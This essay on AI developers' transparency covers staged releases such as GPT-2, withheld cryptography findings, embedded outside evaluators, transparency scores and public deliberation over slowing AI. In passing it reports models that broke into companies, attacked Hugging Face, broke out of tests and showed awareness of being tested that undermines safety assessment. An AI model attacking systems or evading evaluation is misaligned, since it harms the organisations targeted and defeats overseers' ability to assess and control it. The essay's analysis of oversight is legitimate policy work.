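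Critics on the right focus mainly on the price war. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would bring heavy rules that only rich, established companies could afford, and that it would protect Anthropic from newcomers and from models that anyone can download. This objection is strong against broad regulation but weaker against limits that apply only at the frontier, because those slow the leaders and give everyone behind them time to catch up, which a cartel would normally want to prevent. A more serious worry is that companies might use safety talks to settle other matters, such as prices. A narrow waiver with officials present would reduce that danger without removing it.

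Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for an exemption. This is true of anything a company decides by itself, including its own testing and security. Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its six-week delay or its 14-day rule. Kaplan described Pachocki's limits as something laboratories could adopt individually, which may also be the legally safest way to describe them. But a company that limits itself without any assurance about its rivals is choosing to pace alone, which earns nothing in the game if the others race.

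## Openness about capability and openness about risk

Companies that want assurance about their rivals, and outsiders who want to judge those rivals, depend on what the rivals disclose. A developer can be open about capability but closed about risk, giving away its models while hiding their dangers, or the other way round. The usual advice to be more open doesn't distinguish between the two.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are open about capability. Anyone can download the weights of their main models, run them privately and retrain them. But on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly score of how much developers disclose, DeepSeek got 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba got 26. Anthropic does nearly the opposite. The public can't download Claude, but in 2026 the company published a long account of its models' break-ins, including findings that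 contradicted its own earlier explanation.

A company may keep its model weights private because criminals could use them or because rivals could, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. But hiding a bad test result usually protects only the company. Deciding whether to disclose a danger is hard in the few cases where an honest account of it would also teach people how to cause it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

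AI researchers had their first big argument about openness in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. It could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI published a paper and released a small version with about 124 million weights, but held back the full version with 1.5 billion weights, the training data and the training code.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, quote OpenAI's reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model as "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI was worried about fake news stories, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and said that the field would eventually have to decide what to publish.

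Some researchers supported OpenAI, but many prominent ones attacked it. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The worry about futility was fair, because GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a well-known design, so other teams could train their own. The charge of hype was also plausible, since a developer that calls its model too dangerous to release attracts press coverage. Withholding the model also prevented other scientists from checking OpenAI's results.

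OpenAI then released larger versions in steps, with about 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it shared models with a few outside groups studying misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. When researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the output, the full model scored 6.9 out of 10, against 6.7 for the version half its size. By November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

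In August, before OpenAI released its full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size that they had trained on their own imitation of OpenAI's data.

The critics were right that a full-sized model would soon be available to everyone, and that it would do little visible damage. It's less clear that the delay was a mistake. OpenAI didn't know in February how people would use the model, and most researchers lost little by working with the smaller versions for nine months. The delay may even have prevented some misuse, but more likely GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth a fraudster's time.

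OpenAI's later conduct supports the critics' suspicions better than the GPT-2 release does. From 2020 it offered GPT-3, the next model, as an online service and didn't release the weights. In 2023 it left the size, training data and computing power of GPT-4 out of its report on the model, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI had delayed publishing GPT-2 but eventually did so, whereas it set no date for disclosing these details about GPT-4, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason had influenced the decision.

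### What to publish, when and to whom

In the year of the GPT-2 dispute, Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI, calls for AI research to stay open to all and also for limits on publication when misuse would probably endanger the public. They thought most people in the dispute valued both openness and prudence but held different beliefs about the facts, and they sorted these beliefs into three types.

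| Beliefs about | Reasons to hold back | Reasons to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Malicious people could use the research to do serious or even catastrophic harm | Secrecy gives a few rich groups and countries too much control over AI |
| Efficacy | A delay gives others time to build defences | Someone else will soon develop and release the same thing |
| Future needs | Much more dangerous systems are coming soon, so the field should practise now | Such systems are a long way off, so new rules can wait |

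Lipton's charge of futility was a belief about effectiveness, and he was largely right about GPT-2. OpenAI's best argument concerned future needs, and it has held up, since models that could break into companies arrived within about seven years. The table omits the charge of hype because it concerns motive. To address that charge, Whittlestone and Ovadya proposed setting up processes and institutions for publication decisions, so that laboratories couldn't cite misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

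Whittlestone and Ovadya also treated publication as a series of choices. A developer decides what to release, when, and to whom, and can decide differently for the weights, the code and the written paper. The field must also work out which options exist, when to use each one, how to decide, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for the process. Biologists and computer security experts already have bodies that handle such decisions. Whittlestone and Ovadya also suggested assessing the risks at the start of a project, as ethics boards do in medicine, so that researchers can avoid dangerous projects instead of having to withhold the results. They conceded that this is difficult in AI, where much of the work is on general abilities with many uses.

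On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, but that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages, but with Astra it staged access to these abilities instead of the whole model.

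Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) describes the findings of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. In 2025, developers most often released notable models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. Few developers shared their training code, so outside teams could seldom reproduce results or examine how the models were trained.

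Models with downloadable weights are still close behind closed ones. In the ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four best models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, puts the gap at about four months. But it also found that none of 16 notable open releases included the training data details that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Such disclosure is possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

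Developers have also improved how they make release decisions. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it, because anyone who downloaded the weights could try the same thing. METR reviewed the method and published its recommendations that October. However, the company that wants to release or withhold a model still usually makes the final decision, which is what most worried Whittlestone and Ovadya.

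### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement about a much harder case than GPT-2. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. The flaws are in the mathematics and are as old as the methods, so an ordinary software patch won't remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

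They were open about the risk, telling the public that the weaknesses exist, that there is no immediate threat, and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share them. But they were closed about the capability, withholding their methods, the names of the affected systems, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

There is a strong case for disclosing that the weaknesses exist. Fixing them requires everyone to move to the newer standards, a slow and expensive job that banks, governments and software companies would put off without a good reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Switching sooner costs them money, which is some evidence that they believe their own warning.

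Even this much disclosure is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Foreign intelligence services now know that there is something to find and that current AI models can find it. They can also guess that it lies in the older systems that the post-quantum standards replace. But by then it was hardly possible to stay silent. Earlier that week the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, had warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

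Withholding the methods also seems right, although the companies argued that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is true, secrecy only delays those discoveries. But the delay is very useful here, because there is a known defence and more systems adopt it every month. With GPT-2, nobody knew how the public should use the extra nine months.

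Anthropic had made the opposite choice a few months earlier. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected any system in use. The two decisions suggest a sensible rule, which is that developers publish a method when nobody depends on what it breaks, and otherwise give people time to replace it first.

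Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, which would go further than keeping it secret. The companies' statement suggests that they are continuing. Suspending the research would keep them from finding methods that could leak, but defenders would then have no warning if someone else found those methods first.

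The main objection to the companies' handling is that outsiders have to take so much on trust. Nobody without access to the work can check that the threat isn't immediate, and that assurance does little for people whose encrypted messages someone has already copied and stored to read later. The companies could prove that they have a working attack by solving a public challenge problem, but this would reveal which system it breaks. Letting a few independent cryptographers examine the work in confidence and publish their verdict would be safer.

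The missing dates are harder to defend than the missing methods. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody can check that without the dates. The companies may fear that an adversary could work out from the dates which models made the discoveries, but they could at least give the number of days between finding each weakness and reporting it. They also haven't said when they will publish the methods. In computer security, the person who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker, waits for an agreed period and then publishes. The companies could promise to publish their methods once the most important systems have moved to the new standards.

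### Ajeya Cotra's case for public evidence

Most evidence about AI risk is much less dangerous to publish than a way to break encryption. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people who investigate AI companies should publish as much of this evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR and co-wrote its report on the Hugging Face attack, but wrote this essay in a personal capacity.

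The argument starts from the claim that companies will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry, to keep the risk of losing control of AI permanently at an acceptably low level. Nobody can write good standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what each company is doing about it, and how well that works. But companies' safety claims are currently too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

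Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" safety claims, and that outside investigators should act more like scientists, who form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in many ways, and publish it with their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could make their own judgements. Cotra expects three benefits from this.

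Openness about risk would help companies learn from each other. Competitors find it hard to swap detailed information in private for social and legal reasons, and Cotra writes that a private programme has proved very difficult in practice. So researchers at AI companies read their rivals' public reports for help with problems such as monitoring, but the reports often lack the detail needed to copy the methods.

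Events in the summer of 2026 support part of this, since OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins. But Anthropic reacted to the bare news, weeks before METR published its detailed evidence, so the episode is a better argument for quick disclosure than for detailed disclosure. Cotra's argument also gives companies a reason to want one another's evidence but little reason to publish their own, because a company that publishes a good monitoring method takes on the burden while its rivals get the benefit.

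Another benefit is that scientists outside the companies could help write the standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than employees from going faster, so Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's progress is a fair test of this benefit. It let people outside the company argue about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated AI research, when otherwise they would have had only Anthropic's word. Cotra, who had read the report, thought it had. But being able to argue doesn't guarantee influence, since Anthropic's executives still make the decision.

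The remaining benefit Cotra describes is that readers could judge the investigators. If investigators only announced a verdict, a company could hire friendly ones and nobody would notice. Publishing the evidence and methods makes it much easier to see who did a careful job. Cotra admits that the report on the Hugging Face attack fell a little short, since it has an appendix on methods but doesn't include the investigators' prompts or code.

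The November report fell much further short. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions and did, so readers know that it had stronger reasons than it could show them, but not whether those reasons were good. METR also wrote that its view of what might slow Anthropic down had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers would want to check that judgement, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

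Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment earlier in the year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was able to state that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement is very useful to readers, and every outside report should include one or explain why it can't.

Public evidence also has drawbacks. A company that expects to publish every alarming result has a reason not to run the tests. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledged this problem in its proposals, along with the danger of leaking commercial secrets. It suggested that companies could share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Companies could also publish a list of planned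 tests in advance, so outsiders would notice if one went missing.

Some people want to go much further than Cotra's essay does. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, July 2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Under the plan, everyone could see roughly anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and anyone could run the same experiments. The two governments could then spot dangerous research and agree to ban it. This would remove the distinction between openness about risk and openness about capability. It might work under a treaty that stopped countries from racing ahead with what they learned, but without one it would mostly help everyone build more powerful models.

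### Evaluators inside the company

A company that won't publish its evidence can still let a few outsiders see it and report on it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working as embedded evaluators. According to CNA, they have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The French technology site Clubic reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

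The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is worried about sharing the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to do so, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. As a further precaution, METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, can't see the evaluation team's work.

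The company sorts evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | None named so far |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

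Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. This discourages abuse because a public complaint from METR would make Anthropic look worse than most of what it might want to remove. But the deterrent works only if METR is willing to publicly criticize a company whose cooperation it needs.

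These terms look much better than those for the November report, which, according to thezvi, let Anthropic redact anything it liked. That investigation had been running for months, so it probably began under an older agreement. The new terms won't really be tested until there is a report that Anthropic dislikes.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites anonymous sources who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were afraid that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from evaluating two companies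 at the same time. By 8 October, after a dispute, Anthropic had softened its position, at least towards some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. Its account and the sources' can both be true, since the right to approve new evaluators' reports is the kind of control that the sources described. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

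The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger. A rival would like to know how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving, and METR needed the same information to judge how close the company was to recursive self-improvement. A rule that protects all trade secrets would therefore hide some of the most important risks.

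OpenAI's version is more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with four evaluators: METR and three smaller organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but points out that these are short pilots without access to the company's internal chat. Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those were among the models that attacked Hugging Face.

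None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. After Sam Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements. OpenAI instead presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which they probably do, because the accord requires so little.

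Six evaluators may also be too few for Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

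Krell is right about an audit, but six people can do a good investigation. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack learned a great deal in six days, partly because they had one clear question. A small team can also deter misconduct if the company can't predict where it will look. Suppose METR's team can properly examine one in twenty of Anthropic's important decisions, picked at random. A single broken rule would have only a 5% chance of being found, but a company that broke its rules ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting caught at least once. Doubling the team would raise this to about 65%. So the size of the team matters, but it also matters a lot who picks the questions.

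A deeper objection is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Bank examiners answer to a regulator, so a bank can't replace a strict examiner with a more lenient one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for evaluators to have broad access, protection from retaliation, and control over their own findings.

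Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent of it, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of a partnership that involves Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic says the state or a special fund should eventually pay for such work. METR takes no money from the large AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. David Sacks and other critics still doubt METR's independence because both METR and Anthropic have ties to the AI safety movement.

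That last complaint is weaker than it looks, because people in that movement are usually more worried about AI than the companies are, so METR's sympathies should make it more likely to find problems. The greater concern is that METR depends on companies for access. It has admitted that the fear of scaring them off affected how it drafted its report on OpenAI. An outside body that assigned evaluators to companies would largely solve this, even if the companies paid for the evaluators. Until such a body exists, published evidence is the best protection against a lenient evaluator, and Anthropic still has some control over what is published.

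### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Evaluators cover a handful of companies, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of a company's training data to whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
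|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The fall in the average from 58 to 41 makes things look worse than they are. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025, making several stricter. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, that averaged less than 22 points. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

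But some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, including OpenAI (down 14 points), Meta (down 29) and Mistral (down 37). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025.

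The index doesn't separate the two kinds of openness. A developer can earn a point for releasing its weights and another for naming the outsiders who tested the model for dangers. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, pulled up that figure. The other three, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 30. Releasing a model's weights evidently doesn't make a company much more willing to explain the model.

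Companies did relatively well at disclosing which risks they had tested for, but badly at publishing enough about their methods for others to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before its release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is. This fits Cotra's complaint that companies publish their conclusions but keep most of the evidence private.

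Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the researchers scored, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable model, so its secrets are probably worth less to a rival.

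These scores date from December 2025, before the incidents that pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to reveal more about their tests, pretraining and mistakes. Both might score higher now on the risk indicators. The researchers were more pessimistic about openness on training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. They didn't expect the market to make companies more open in many of these areas, and suggested that governments consider requiring disclosure.

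## The argument for discussing costs and benefits in public

A developer could get full marks for transparency and still make every important decision alone. The argument for public discussion has five premises:

1. Developers' choices change the size of AI's risks and benefits.
2. Those risks and benefits fall largely on people outside the companies.
3. The people they fall on have a claim to a say.
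4. They can't use that say without what developers know.
5. Discussion does more good than harm.

Critics of AI companies' public warnings mostly attack the last premise, but the others have weak points too.

### Who decides and who lives with the results

When Dario Amodei started working on AI, people sometimes talked about it as having a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei came to think that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how its developer tested them. Whether people keep control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it and whether anyone is willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

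Amodei has a stake in the claim that the risk isn't fixed, since Anthropic would otherwise have little reason to exist. The events of summer 2026 are better evidence for the claim than his word. There would probably have been less harm if Anthropic had kept the training tasks it left out of Mythos 5, or if OpenAI had properly monitored the tests that went wrong.

A sceptic can object that if one company holds back, a rival will build the same thing a few months later, much as two graduates copied GPT-2. This weakens the case for asking one company to stop, but strengthens the case for asking the public. If only the industry as a whole can change the timing, the decision belongs to whoever can bind the whole industry, which means governments and the voters who choose them. The objection is also fairly convincing only about whether a capability will exist. It is much less convincing about how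 any particular model behaves, because a careless rival doesn't force other companies to be careless.

Outsiders would bear most of the costs of a disaster. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a disaster killed a million people and courts valued each life at $1 million, the damages would be $1 trillion. That is more than seven times the $131.7 billion in cash that Anthropic held at the end of June, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. The victims and their governments would have to bear the rest.

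AI executives would die in a global catastrophe like anyone else, but they have much more to gain from taking the risk. Amodei and six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or about $21 billion each on average. Someone with that much to gain might in good faith accept a risk that a stranger would refuse.

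The benefits also fall mostly outside the companies. A patient whose life is saved by a drug that AI helped to discover gains far more from it than the developer does. After the share sale, Amodei spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable. People who would die waiting for a treatment are as much outsiders as people who would die in a catastrophe, so this premise doesn't by itself favour caution.

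### A claim to a say

People have a stronger claim to a say in a decision about a product when the possible harm is very serious and they can't avoid it by refusing to buy the product. A catastrophe from AI would meet both conditions, as would the loss of a whole type of job, but a chatbot with an annoying personality would meet neither. Being affected isn't enough on its own, because many products affect people who never agreed to them. For example, nobody holds a referendum on a new supermarket, even if it will put the corner shop out of business.

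The case for public discussion draws on deliberative democracy, the theory that people affected by a policy should have the chance to reason about it together and be heard. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, a research centre on democracy at Stanford University, applies this theory to AI. It argues that because large technology companies have led the way in AI, they may overlook how ordinary people see the costs and benefits "for the sake of market competition and profit".

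In October 2025 a group that included Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. That would come close to giving the public a veto, which is harder to defend than a hearing, because a majority who felt safe enough without new medicines could block them for a minority who needed them. The argument for public discussion requires only that people can put their case to decision-makers and vote for politicians who will overrule them.

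*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers*, an essay that appeared in 2019 after OpenAI held back GPT-2, takes the opposite view. It argues that policymakers are too slow and understand too little of the technology, and that journalists have an incentive to sensationalise it. It says researchers therefore have to think through the consequences themselves, as people in biotechnology and computer security already do, and work with others who understand the social effects.

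The complaint about journalists has some truth in it, and researchers should think about consequences. But leaving ethics to researchers would often mean leaving it to their employers, because many of the researchers who know most about the most capable models now work for the companies that sell them. And when two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly, the executives kept to the schedule.

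Expertise also settles only part of the question. Road engineers can estimate how many deaths a lower speed limit would prevent, but this doesn't entitle them to decide how much extra travelling time everyone should accept. The public seems comfortable with this division of labour. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults on who should determine the course of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a close second. People who distrust AI companies don't seem to distrust experts in general. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of 734 survey respondents in French-speaking Switzerland trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted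 technology companies.

### What only developers know

Outsiders can already argue about AI using the news and their own experience of chatbots, but these sources don't show how fast unreleased models are improving, how often a model misbehaved in testing, or what a company's safety staff would do with six more months.

Developers don't know all of this either. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its growing use of AI in its own research might make its models advance faster than its safety measures. Mint reports that the company added that much of its evidence on this comes from "lagging indicators", which show a change only after it has happened. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, a leaked draft also conceded that models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

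Developers' uncertainty is itself important information for the public. One voter who learns that the best-informed company can't measure its own pace may want more caution, and another may decide that forecasts of catastrophe are guesswork. Both would be responding to something relevant that they couldn't have learned from using a chatbot.

The public can understand many of the facts that bear on AI, though people also object that the evidence is too technical. Some of it is, but a patient deciding on an operation needs the surgeon to explain the odds and the alternatives, not how to make the incision. Many of the facts about AI are no harder to understand than those odds. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety work, and anyone can form an opinion about that. The draft prospectus gave no figure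 for how much money Anthropic spends on safety, which would be just as easy to understand.

Some facts are information hazards, like the methods for breaking encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld. But people need few such facts to discuss whether AI is worth its risks. A safety budget or a count of failed tests wouldn't help a criminal. Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to this discussion, as the negotiations over embedded evaluators showed.

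### A year's delay in invented numbers

An example shows which questions developers' evidence can settle. Suppose that developers could delay their next generation of models by a year. A million people would die because new medicines arrived later. But researchers would have more time to make the models safe, which would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing a billion people by 0.2 percentage points.

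A reduction of 0.2 percentage points, applied to a billion lives, is two million, so the delay would save two million lives on average and lose one million. If the extra year lowered the chance by only 0.05 points, the delay would save 500,000 lives on average and still lose a million, so it would do more harm than good.

| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to later medicine | Balance |
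|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 saved |
| 0.1 points | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Even |
| 0.05 points | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 lost |

Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation is still useful because it shows that people who agree about everything else only have to argue about whether a year's work is worth more or less than 0.1 percentage points.

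The answer depends on how large the initial risk was and how much of it a year's work would remove. To lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, researchers would have to remove a fiftieth of a 10% risk but a fifth of a 1% risk, which would be much harder to do in a year.

In his September essay proposing that the industry slow down, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, if developers used it to advance alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Suppose a two-year delay would halve the risk. If the risk started at 1%, the delay would remove 0.5 percentage points and save five million expected lives, while slower medicine would cause two million deaths. If the risk started at 0.1%, the delay would remove 0.05 points and save only 500,000 expected lives, with the same two million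 deaths from slower medicine. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei that extra time would greatly reduce the risk and still oppose the delay.

Developers hold much of the evidence on these quantities, such as how often their models break out of tests, whether newer models do so less, and how long past safety improvements took. But doctors and drug regulators know more about how quickly a discovery becomes a treatment, and if clinical trials are the main cause of delay, a year without better AI might lead to far fewer than a million extra deaths. Developers also have a financial interest in a low estimate of the danger and a high estimate of the benefits, so outsiders should check both.

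Even with perfect estimates, people could disagree about what to do. If the delay reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points, there would be a 998 in 1,000 chance that it prevented nothing and a million people died because of it. Some people would think a small chance of preventing a catastrophe didn't justify those deaths. Others would say that a billion deaths at once would be more than a thousand times as bad as a million, because the survivors might also lose their governments, hospitals and food supply. If they counted each death in a catastrophe as twice as bad as a death from the delay, the delay would break even at a reduction of 0.05 points instead of 0.1.

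People might weigh the interests of the sick differently from those of the healthy, or count future generations who would never be born. Training language models doesn't make anyone better at these judgements. Developers are entitled to an opinion, like everyone else, but their expertise isn't a reason to let them decide these questions.

The example also counts only deaths. Anyone making a real decision would have to consider lost jobs, surveillance and the power of a few large companies, as well as cheaper services and scientific discoveries. It is hard to see how anyone could judge how much these things matter to millions of people without asking some of them.

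### Warnings from people with shares to sell

A discussion can do harm if the people who start it are misleading everyone else. Gary Marcus suspected that OpenAI's and Anthropic's talk of slowing down was "pre-IPO marketing", and by June 2026 many others were making similar complaints. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they're bad. Anthropic had just suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after filing confidentially to sell shares.

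Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in the public version of its prospectus, filed in October, to risks. Companies that sell shares usually list many risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, pointed out to CBS News, but Anthropic's list was still long. Going by the page counts in Hindustan Times, risks took up about 28% of its prospectus, compared with about 14% of the one that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, published in June.

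The most quoted words are that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Headlines tended to drop the sentence's condition, which is that this could happen if people don't develop, deploy and operate the systems with appropriate safeguards. In the same document, Anthropic also suggested that it was especially well placed to deal with the danger, so the warning is partly an argument for buying its shares rather than those of a less careful company.

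Investors were not put off. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its shares briefly rose enough to value it at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

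Anthropic's share price doesn't show that investors disbelieve the warning. If AI killed everyone, shares in Anthropic would be worthless, but so would supermarket shares, government bonds and cash. An investor who thinks extinction fairly likely therefore has no financial reason to prefer any of these to Anthropic. The price does reflect smaller disasters that would hurt Anthropic more than other companies, such as a ruinous lawsuit or a government ban, so investors probably expect the company to survive those.

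The warning is also weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe, because a company would have included it whether it was sincere or cynical. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a risk but rarely have much reason to sue one that exaggerates a risk, so lawyers have an incentive to list every risk they can think of.

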